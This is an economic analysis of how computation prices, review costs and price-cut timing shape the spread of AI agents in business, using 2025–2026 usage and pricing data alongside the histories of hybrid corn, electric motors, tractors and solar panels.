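Suppose the wage is $50 an hour, a unit of computation costs $100, review takes a fifth of an hour and γ is 1. Review then costs $10, leaving $40, which buys 0.4 units of computation, so k* is 0.4. Esposito and Zhang assume that tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, so AI does 20% of them, which is the share their simulations start with. If the AI becomes 50% more efficient, k* rises to 0.6 and the share to 30%. If the firm instead stops reviewing, k* rises only to 0.5 and the share to 25%.

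The actual increase from better efficiency would probably be smaller than this, because in the full model supplying more computation costs more per unit, so p rises when every firm wants more at once. The model also assumes that existing businesses already have the means to deploy AI. Esposito and Zhang note that if a firm had to pay for integration first, the later savings would have to cover that too, which is the same problem the bakery faces.

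The wage is in the formula's numerator, so a highly paid employee's work reaches the cutoff before equally difficult work by a low-paid employee. Work that is easy to check has a low v, so it also reaches the cutoff early. The formula doesn't include harm to anyone outside the firm, unless that harm leads the firm to spend longer on review.

### What Anthropic's business customers did

In this example, a 10% fall in the price of computation would bring in about 11% more tasks. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), firms have so far responded less than that. The report covers a million anonymised records from August 2025 of businesses using Anthropic's Claude models through the API, which lets a customer's own software call a model and charges by the token. An automated system sorted the records by the Department of Labor's task categories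 and by whether the customer had handed over the task or worked through it with Claude.

In 77% of the records, the customer had handed the task over to Claude, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary Claude app. Not all of these records involve autonomous agents in the sense used here, because a program that sends Claude one document to summarise has also handed over a task. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 44% of the recorded use, while the least-used 80% of task categories together accounted for only 10.5%.

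More expensive tasks were more common. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet customers used Claude for them far more. Writing a program takes more tokens than answering a question about a shop's stock, but it is also worth more. When Appel and colleagues allowed for the type of occupation and the way people worked with Claude, they found that customers used it 0.29% less for a task that cost 1% more. At that rate, a 10% lower cost would go with only about 3% more use.

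They call this result preliminary. Everyone in the sample was already a customer, so we can learn little from it about firms that the cost has kept away. In the same month, only 9.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The result also compares tasks at one set of prices, so it doesn't show what happens when the price of everything drops by 80% in a day, or when a competitor is cheaper.

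The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the customer chooses to use, and customers use more where they expect a greater return. The controls are unlikely to remove all of this effect, so the true response to price may be stronger than 0.29.

Still, Appel and colleagues give a plausible reason why price might not be the main obstacle. Claude needs a lot of background information to do complicated work. For programming, that information is usually in one place, the code. But a sales strategy may depend on things that several people know and nobody has written down, and cheaper tokens don't supply that information.

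### The bills of 2026

A business that pays little attention to the cost of each task can run up a very large bill, as Uber did when it spent its 2026 AI budget in four months. A Chinese trade-press article, 虎嗅网's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI coding tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each. Uber had encouraged this and ranked employees by how much they used the tools.

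The $1,500 monthly cap that followed applies separately to each tool an employee uses, so an engineer with two tools can spend $3,000, and employees can ask for an exception (江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*). By Stakenborg's figures, $1,500 would pay a skilled employee for ten hours at $150 an hour, or buy computation equivalent to about 85 hours of human work at $17.60 an hour. Most of Uber's engineers could presumably work much as before under the cap.

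Other companies also set limits. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, that Meta was reining in what its staff spent, and that Amazon dropped its own leaderboard of AI use. The bill had reached $7,500 per employee per month at the heaviest-spending firms. *企业AI账单失控* (赵) reports that Walmart ended unlimited use of a tool that makes spreadsheets and presentations. It also describes an unnamed company that gave its staff unlimited use of Claude and spent $500 million in a month.

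Prices per token had been falling all this time, but Constantin says agents tripled what companies spent. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain says that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, which costs their company $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

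The agents don't necessarily cost more than the people. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) cites data from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks software teams, in which the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others but spent ten times as much on it. If an ordinary developer spends Wang's $200 a month, a heavy user spends $2,000, and the extra $1,800 buys a second developer's worth of output for the price of twelve hours of work. That would be a bargain if the extra output were worth as much as a second developer's, but managers have reason to doubt that it is. The same article reports that another company, Faros AI, found that programmers' output and the number of errors in their code rose together.

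So the caps look more like ordinary budgeting than the barrier the safety argument depends on. Firms had already deployed the agents when they found the money running out. They couldn't tell how much of the spending was useful, and they cut what was easiest to do without. Wang complains of people who use one of Anthropic's most capable models to write emails, and companies now look for software that sends easy requests to a cheaper model.

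By late summer, Uber's technology chief was saying that the period of maximum AI spending was coming to an end, according to *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three weeks later, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company's AI costs had fallen while its use of AI had risen. At Uber, pressure on costs led to cheaper and greater use of AI.

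### How far adoption has got

These companies are not typical. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses about AI, and Esposito and Zhang collect the results. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, and by October 2025, 10% did. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to 17%, and by October 2026 it was 24%. That April, 19.8% of firms were using AI and 23% expected to be using it within six months, so businesses forecast their own adoption fairly well.

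Large firms are ahead in adopting AI. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, note that 35.3% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI in March 2026. They also had a language model score how deeply each of the largest listed companies had adopted AI, based on what its annual report said. In 2025, 11% had made AI a core part of the business, and another 10% used it in production and expected a financial result. The two groups together made up 5% of the companies in 2022. About two-thirds of the companies in the 2025 groups were technology firms.

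Neither the Census question nor the scores distinguish autonomous agents from chatbots that draft letters, so the share of firms that use agents must be lower than 24%, by an unknown amount. The scores also stop in 2025, before the year of the large bills. The figures are still consistent with gradual adoption, since three-quarters of American firms told the Census Bureau in October 2026 that they didn't use AI.

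Cost is only one of three things that Yu and colleagues say affect how fast firms adopt AI. A system has to be accurate enough, and accuracy is expensive. The firm has to reorganise its work and retrain its staff, and profits may dip before they rise. It also takes on new risks, including the risk that one company's mistakes spread to its suppliers and customers. This is the economists' account, not a survey of managers. Executives quoted by ABC News also worry about data. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned that customers hand over their proprietary information to AI developers on top of the money they pay for tokens, though he was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

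A price cut would reduce the first of these obstacles somewhat but do little about the others. That supports the expectation of slow adoption, but it also means that some of the delay people blame on the price of agents has other causes and would remain if agents were free.

### Does the order follow the risk?

Firms adopt AI first where it saves the most money, which the cutoff formula shows is work with high wages, modest computing needs and easy checks. So cost won't necessarily hold back the most dangerous uses longest. If it did, it would protect people even if adoption were fast overall.

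Easy checking is the most helpful of these. It helped bring agents to programming first, so many of the early failures were ones somebody would notice. But the lessons may not carry over to work that is harder to check. A company that learns to catch its coding agent's mistakes with automatic tests has learned little about catching mistakes in a sales strategy, for which no such test exists.

Automation can come early even in work with serious consequences, such as airport security, where a missed bomb can kill hundreds of people. Li and colleagues ranked occupations by how much of the work vision systems could profitably take over if the firms in each industry group shared a system. Transportation security screeners came first, at 24% of their working time, nearly all of it through full automation. The system is cheap to build because the images are standardised and it has few kinds of object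 to tell apart. Zoologists, whose misidentifications rarely hurt anyone, came much lower. Their work was only partly worth automating because a system that identifies animals has to distinguish some 260 kinds.

Li and colleagues' calculation accounts for danger only through the accuracy it requires of the system, which they set at the typical error rate of people who do the job now. That may be too lenient for a shared system. If every checkpoint ran the same one, an object that got past it once would get past it everywhere, whereas human screeners make different mistakes, so somebody who gets a weapon past one can't count on getting it past the next. These figures describe where a vision system would be profitable. Airports may well choose not to use one, but rules or caution would be the reason rather than cost.

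By contrast, suppose an agent could work out new settings for a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, but an engineer had to redo almost the whole calculation before anyone used them. If review takes 95% of an hour and the other figures match the earlier example, review costs $47.50 of the $50 wage and leaves $2.50 for computation. The cutoff falls from 0.4 units to 0.025. If the task needs 0.4 units, the price of computation has to fall to one-sixteenth of its current level before the agent is worth using.

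In this case the cost holds back a dangerous use, but only while the company requires the engineer's full review. If the company accepted a check that took 12 minutes, the agent would break even at today's price, and any drop in that price would make it the cheaper choice.

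## How fast prices fall and how long adoption then takes

How long cost keeps firms from giving a task to agents depends on how fast that cost falls. Published estimates of the fall range from 17% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mainly because researchers measured different prices, only some of which affect whether a firm gives a task to an agent.

### What researchers have measured

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast prices fell for models that matched a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. It used six benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, PhD-level science and programming. For each score, it fitted a trend to the prices of the models that matched the score at a new lowest price per token. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

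The steepest of these trends began after January 2024, so they cover little more than a year. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, which most agents run on. These models use far more tokens per answer, so their price per token understates what they cost to use. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI conceded that its earlier figures weren't ideal evidence, partly for this reason and partly because developers may have tuned their models to familiar tests. Its newer estimate, which it calls very rough, is that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

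The price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task, as an example from the reply shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 could get the same score with 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

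*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on PhD-level science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

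The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is the closest to what agents do, because a model has to fix real software bugs, but it also has the weakest evidence. Prices there fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, based on only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a rise of almost half.

The cost also fell much faster for good performance than for poor performance, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Yet the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can happen at once. Tokens become ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. A firm that insists on record performance therefore pays more each year,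 though it could get last year's performance for far less. Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because a new capability may start out more expensive than the one before it and still become cheap quickly.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used market data instead of tests. They followed 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They calculated a hedonic index, which economists use when the product itself keeps changing. It estimates how much of a model's price is associated with its capability, speed and other features, then tracks what a model with the same features would cost each week. That price fell 71% a year, so it halved in less than seven months.

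The average price buyers paid for a token fell by only 17% a year, because they took most of the improvement as better models. For example, OpenAI announced its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at the same price as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Customers who switched got a better model but no price cut.

A 71% fall is a 3.4-fold drop, smaller than in Gundlach and colleagues' main results, partly because the index covers every kind of model, including those that are poor value. When they included all their models, the cost on the science questions fell 3.8-fold a year, close to the index's fall.

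*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the computation needed for the same task falls, and gets a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in hardware costs at 30% a year. Together, these figures imply that the cost of the same task falls by a factor of 3.6 a year. This is again close to the index, although Tadepalli's main estimate comes from Gundlach's group and so isn't independent evidence. Tadepalli also warns that the underlying sources disagree by a factor of ten.

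Cost is a barrier to using an agent for a particular task, and the task's difficulty doesn't change when a better model comes out. The relevant price is therefore that of a fixed level of performance, which fell by between 71% and 90% a year on the more careful estimates. The 17% figure doesn't measure this, because it describes customers' bills.

### Why prices fall in steps

Developers improve their models continually, but customers benefit only when a new version comes out. Zhang and colleagues explain the wait between releases with a simple model in which every release has a fixed cost, including testing, safety work and server setup. A very small improvement wins few customers, so the developer waits until the improvement is large enough to repay that cost. A higher fixed cost leads to a longer wait and a larger improvement. A government that required more testing before each release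 might therefore lengthen the time between releases but also make each change bigger.

The table uses Epoch AI's data to show the steps in which the price fell for one level of performance, the score that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on the PhD-level science questions in June 2024. It lists the models that later matched that score at a new lowest price.

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
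|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | $0.48 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The price fell 33-fold in less than eight months, in three steps. The largest came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its V3 model and the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, R1, both cost about a tenth as much as rival models. Zhang and colleagues found that the rivals barely cut their prices in the next eight weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same price for as long as it was on the marketplace, so a firm that stayed with it paid as much in February as in June. Switching to the cheapest equivalent cut the price by 97%.

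A sudden drop in price causes a sudden rise in adoption only if buyers respond quickly. Buyers on OpenRouter do, because a developer can switch models by changing one line in a program. The typical leading model there lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. The data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect firms that have carefully tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly.

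Most price drops are smaller than DeepSeek's, and they come often. Rivals released between 48 and 74 comparable or better models during the life of each of the four flagship models that Zhang and colleagues examined, a rate of more than one every two weeks. Because so many developers release models at different times, the overall market price falls fairly smoothly, apart from an occasional large drop.

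Developers rarely reprice a model that is already on sale. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and the changes to heavily used models were as likely to be increases as cuts. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised that of V4 Flash in August 2026, once customers were regularly using the models at low launch prices. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, about five weeks after announcing the model, was therefore unusual. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, Stenlund (2026) also attributes that summer's cuts to competition from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, that were winning business customers in the United States and Europe.

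The price of agents' work also falls in steps. On 24 July 2026, little more than a month after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half Fable 5's price per token. In Anthropic's tests, the two scored within 0.5% of each other on a coding benchmark, according to a July article in 虎嗅网. On a computer-use benchmark, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best score at about a third of the cost. Woolf says that users' experience of Opus 5 was more mixed than these results suggest, so the true saving at equal quality was probably smaller. Still, a firm that had ruled out an agent in June because of its price had reason to recalculate in July.

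### Prices and computing power in late 2026

The price war continued into the autumn. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September. According to *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026), customers used 79% more paid tokens in November than in October, at an average price 39% lower, so their spending rose by only 8%. That one-month price drop is larger than the drop Zhang and colleagues found in a typical year. One month is a poor guide to a trend, though, and use was already growing quickly, so the lower price can't explain the whole 79% increase.

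The cost of supplying tokens, however, rose. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents for GPUs, the chips that run the models, went up during 2026. He argues that AI costs more to provide than customers pay for it, and that the gap is widening. If so, investors are covering part of the cost of every task an agent does, and prices could rise when they stop. Regulators could not count on such a rise, because customers have cheap alternatives. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were also slowing their spending most, and that a fairly cheap model could do a lot of their work.

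A shortage of computing power could also interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. A shortage would affect agents first because they reread a long record of their work at each step. Epoch AI calculated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. Epoch AI expected the best models to become more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyone else moved to smaller ones. But it also expected the smaller models to quickly match what the best models could do before.

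There were signs of a compute shortage that spring. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers reach their session limits faster at busy times and stopped flat-rate subscriptions from covering use through some outside tools. Limits like these restrict the use of agents but don't show up in any price index.

Supply has since grown, perhaps faster than Epoch AI expected. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity for agents' work grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power. By early December, some developers had spare servers and were renting them to others, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The rising rents suggest that chips are still scarce overall. But the shortage has not stopped token prices from falling, and there is little evidence so far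 that it will keep agents expensive.

### From price to adoption

How long adoption takes depends on how fast the price of agents falls and how much tasks differ in what they are worth. If every task had the same adoption threshold, agents would take over all of them on the day the price reached it. The more the thresholds differ, the further the price has to fall between the first tasks agents take over and the last.

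A simple assumption is that the thresholds are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits things that vary by multiples, such as incomes. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If an agent costs the same for every task, the median task is worth $20 and σ is 1.5, then a tenth of tasks are worth more than $137 and a tenth less than $2.92.

With a median threshold of m and a price of p, the share of tasks worth giving to an agent is

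share = Φ((ln m − ln p)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The share is 10% when ln p is 1.28σ above ln m, and 90% when ln p is 1.28σ below it. In between, ln p has to fall by 2.56σ. If it falls by g each year, then

adoption window = 2.56σ/g

When σ is 1.5, 2.56σ is 3.84, so the price has to fall 47-fold, from $137 to $2.92. If the price falls 71% a year, 29% of it remains after each year, so g is −ln 0.29, or 1.24, and the window is 3.84/1.24, or 3.1 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

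| Price measured | Annual fall | Adoption window (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 21 years |
| Price at fixed quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 3.1 years |
| Cost at fixed performance, lower figure (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold | 2.4 years |
| Cost at fixed performance, upper figure (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| Price at fixed performance, median (Epoch AI, 2025) | 50-fold | 1 year |
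| Price at fixed performance, steepest (Epoch AI, 2025) | 900-fold | 7 months |

Based on the price of completing a task of fixed difficulty, institutions have two or three years to learn how to use AI agents safely. The average price of a token alone would misleadingly suggest two decades of gradual change. Two or three years is enough for an institution that can correct a fault within a few months, but not for one that needs several years to write a rule.

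### A sudden cut

The formula assumes that the price falls steadily. If a new model instead cut the price tenfold overnight when agents were doing 10% of tasks, the price would drop from $137 to $13.70, and the share of tasks worth giving to an agent would jump to about 60%. An 80% cut like Luna's would raise the share to 42%.

If prices fall by a steady 71% a year, the same tenfold fall takes 22 months. If they fall tenfold a year, it takes twelve months, and adoption still ends up at 60%. At current rates of decline, a sudden cut therefore removes between one and two years of time to learn. If prices were otherwise falling by only 17% a year, a tenfold fall would take more than twelve years, and a single release like DeepSeek's would remove all of that time.

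### Costs that don't fall with the price of tokens

The $137 may include more than computation. Suppose half of it pays for other things, mostly a person's time for checking, which costs the same whatever the price of tokens. A tenfold cut in the price of computation would then lower the total from $137 to about $75 and raise the share worth giving to an agent from 10% to only 19%. Free computation would raise it to only 21%.

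For half of all tasks to be worth automating, the total cost has to fall to $20, so the part that doesn't fall can be at most 15% of the original cost. For 90% of tasks, that part can be at most 2%. On Stakenborg's figures for an eight-hour task, each attempt costs $141 in computation and $240 in checking, so checking is 63% of the total. If computation became free but checking costs stayed the same, about one task in six would be worth automating.

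In this model, the cost of checking agents' work mostly limits how far adoption goes. If half the cost never falls, agents eventually do 21% of tasks instead of all of them. The adoption window, measured against that lower total, is still about three years when the rest of the cost falls 71% a year. People therefore get no more time to learn how to use agents safely, but agents do fewer tasks while they learn.

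The limit also lasts only as long as the other costs do. Those costs fall as agents become more reliable, so the one-week task became about 90% cheaper between February and November 2026 on the three-month trend. The cost of the eight-hour task fell only from $998 to about $477, because even an agent that never failed would cost $381 for one attempt and one check. Checking is therefore a firmer limit on tasks that agents already do well than on long tasks they are just starting to manage.

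### How much the model leaves out

Nobody has measured σ for agents, and the window is proportional to it. If σ were 3, every window would be twice as long, and a sudden tenfold price cut would raise adoption from 10% to 30% instead of 60%. If σ were 0.75, every window would be half as long, and the same cut would raise adoption to 96%.

σ may be larger than 1.5 for the economy as a whole. Svanberg and colleagues described some vision tasks that wouldn't justify a $1,000 system and others that would justify a $100 million one. If that range covers 95% of tasks, σ is about 2.9, and the window is about six years when prices fall 71% a year. But much of the range comes from differences in firm size, which matter less when firms pay by the task.

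Another hint comes from Anthropic's business customers, who used Claude 0.29% less for a task that cost 1% more. In the model with σ at 1.5, a 1% price change at 10% adoption changes adoption by about 1.2%. A response as weak as 0.29% would require a σ of about 6, which gives a window of over twelve years. But the true response may be stronger than 0.29%, in which case σ is smaller.

Within a single trade, σ may be much smaller. Every insurer pays a clerk roughly the same amount to settle a simple claim, so the price of agents becomes low enough for all of them at about the same time. With σ at 0.3, the middle 80% of thresholds lie within a factor of about two of each other, and if prices fall 71% a year, the window is just over seven months. A sudden 80% price cut would take adoption from 10% to nearly everyone. If the cut applied to only half the cost, adoption would still reach about two-thirds.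 The whole economy could therefore adopt agents over many years while each trade changed over in months. That is bad for learning by doing, because firms that might share a fault would all deploy at nearly the same time.

The model also assumes that firms act as soon as an agent pays for itself. In practice they have to notice the new price, run a trial, and connect the agent to their systems. Suppose that each year firms get around to half of the worthwhile tasks they haven't yet handed over. After the overnight tenfold cut, adoption would rise from 10% to 35% in the first year and to about 48% in the second, on its way to 60%. Without any delay, a steady 71% fall would take it to 32% in the first year. An ordinary amount of delay can thus make a sudden cut look much like a gradual one. (How long firms really take is a matter for the history of earlier technologies.)

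The highest price a buyer will accept can also change. A manager who follows Cohen's advice not to ration AI will accept a higher price, which has the same effect on adoption as a price cut and can happen without a new release.

### Speed, suddenness or the remaining costs

The three influences are easiest to compare over a single year, starting from 10% adoption with σ at 1.5 and no delay.

| Fall in the price of computation over the year | Share of tasks after a year, if computation is the whole cost | Share of tasks after a year, if computation is half the cost |
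|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 71% | 32% | 16% |
| 90% (tenfold) | 60% | 19% |

The share of cost that doesn't fall affects adoption most, followed by the speed of the price fall and, over a year, its suddenness. If computation is the whole cost, adoption grows by a fifth at the slowest of these rates and sixfold at the fastest. If computation is only half the cost, adoption less than doubles even at the fastest rate. A tenfold price cut leads to the same 60% adoption after a year whether it comes on the first day or gradually. The timing matters mainly in the first few months, and firms' own delays reduce even that difference.

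How suddenly prices fall matters more within a single trade, where most firms have similar price thresholds for adopting agents and one large cut can bring in nearly all of them. It also matters more where switching is easy. Developers on OpenRouter can respond to a new release the same afternoon, whereas a hospital has to test an agent and retrain its staff, and prices may fall several times before it finishes.

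The remaining costs are mostly people's time, so the strongest of the three brakes depends on firms continuing to pay for that time. In programming they often don't have to, because automatic tests do much of the checking. Computation is close to the whole cost there, so the left-hand column of shares is the better guide. If that cost falls 71% a year, the share of tasks worth giving to an agent triples in a year.

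## How earlier technologies spread, and what part cost played

A firm that hasn't deployed an agent may be held up by a price delay, meaning the technology doesn't yet pay for itself. It may instead face a reorganisation delay, in which the technology would pay for itself but the user first has to rebuild a plant, retrain staff or change what people earn for doing the job. High cost causes only price delays. Both kinds of delay slowed earlier technologies, but in very different proportions.

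The two delays can also overlap. Suppose agents will cost an insurer more than they save for another two years, and the insurer needs three years to get its records and staff ready. If it starts preparing now, it deploys in three years, and the high price hasn't delayed deployment at all. If it waits for the price to fall before it prepares, it deploys in five years.

### Hybrid corn

In the early 1930s American seed companies began to sell hybrid corn, which yielded 15 to 20% more than the corn farmers had grown before. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each state and crop district:

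share = K/(1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, b is the speed, t is the time in years, and a sets the starting date. The adoption window, measured against the ceiling, is 4.4/b years.

In a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) counted good hybrids as having arrived in a district once they were planted on 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South's delay was at least partly due to supply. A hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most.

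Once hybrid seed was on sale, farmers in Iowa also switched to it faster than farmers in Alabama, partly because it was more profitable for them. The percentage gain in yield was about the same everywhere, but a 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50 and only 3 to an acre that yields 20. Profit also helped to explain what share of the corn land was eventually planted with hybrids. By 1959 the share was nearly 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and a farmer could lose money on the seed.

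Griliches acknowledged that almost everywhere corn was poor, the people were poor too. This makes it hard to tell whether farmers in those places were slow to adopt hybrid corn because the profit was small or because they lacked schooling or money. The dry western districts were among the few exceptions. Farmers there weren't especially poor, but adoption was still slow.

Even where hybrid corn was very profitable, farmers took years to switch to it. They doubted that it was any good, and almost none of them planted their whole crop with it the first time. They needed no new buildings and could test the seed on a few acres, so their delay is a fair measure of how long caution holds up adoption when there are few other obstacles. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, calculate from Griliches's estimates that the adoption window ranged from 4 to 12 years, depending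 on the area.

### Electric motors

Factory owners had far more to change than corn farmers did. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. The engine, shaft and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one.

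The price of power can't explain much of this. Energy made up about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of producing a typical item, so free electricity would have saved an owner at most 3%. The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and stop one department without stopping the rest. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers that factories often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it needed several times the power.

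Yet most owners took another two decades. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay largely to the old factories. Their steam or water power still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. In the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily, they could build new single-storey factories designed around electric motors. The electric share rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

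Price still played some part. Electricity rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914 to 1917. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which made saving labour more worthwhile. Keeping an old steam engine was also a decision about cost. But the cost of a new factory mattered most, and cheaper motors or power did little to lower it.

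A company whose claims system works well enough is in a similar position today. But computation makes up a larger share of the cost of using agents than power did of the cost of running a factory. It was 37% of the cost of each attempt at the eight-hour task costed earlier, so a fall in the price of computation should matter more than a fall in electricity rates did.

### Tractors

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to replace them with tractors. Sally Clarke, for example, estimated that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one.

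Manuelli and Seshadri tested this with a model that has no barriers to adoption. Farmers rent tractors, horses, land and labour as they need them, and choose the most profitable mix each year. Manuelli and Seshadri used the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 to calculate how many tractors these farmers would use, and the results closely followed the real S-shaped curve.

"Frictionless Technology Diffusion: The Case of Tractors" gives two reasons why it made sense for farmers to wait before buying a tractor. First, tractors kept improving. The average price changed little after 1920, but by the paper's index, quality more than doubled by 1955. Second, horses required more labour than tractors, and labour stayed cheap for a long time. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. If wages are held at their 1910 level,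 the paper's model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s than farmers actually had. If quality is held at its 1910 level instead, the shortfall is much larger.

The test is weaker than the close fit suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri set the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also smoothed prices over five years, partly to stand in for the cost of adjusting. After 1940, farmers in the model get rid of horses much faster than real farmers did, so reorganising probably caused some delay that the model doesn't capture.

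Tractors also improved by gaining new uses. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross found that they spread rapidly in the few kinds of farm work that early models could do, and reached the rest only when the machines became more general. Agents have followed a similar course so far, starting with programming. A manager who turned down an agent with a one-hour time horizon and accepts one with a forty-hour horizon hasn't necessarily become less cautious. And because the cost ratio includes a wage, agents could slow their own spread by pushing wages down, much as falling farm wages may have slowed the switch from horses to tractors in the early 1930s.

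### Solar panels and soccer balls

Pakistan's recent switch to solar power shows how fast people can adopt a technology when its price falls and they have little to reorganise. According to Ember's *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, panels on homes, farms and businesses produced 10% of the country's electricity in the 2023 financial year and 28% in 2025. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* reports that the price of imported panels fell from $0.35 a watt in 2017 to about $0.08 by 2025.

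Falling panel prices were only one cause of solar's growth in Pakistan. The World Resources Institute reports that grid electricity became 155% more expensive in three years, while world panel prices fell by nearly half. If both changes happened over the same period, panels became about 80% cheaper relative to grid power. Pakistan also exempted panels from import duty and sales tax and paid owners generously for surplus power, and its grid was unreliable. If solar's share of generation follows a logistic curve toward 100%, its rise from 10 to 28% in two years implies an adoption window of seven years, or a little over five if the ceiling is 50%.

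In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues describe how they invented a way to cut material with less waste and gave it free to a random group of soccer ball manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it. The firms typically paid their cutters and printers by the piece. The new method at first slowed down these workers, who got nothing for saving material.

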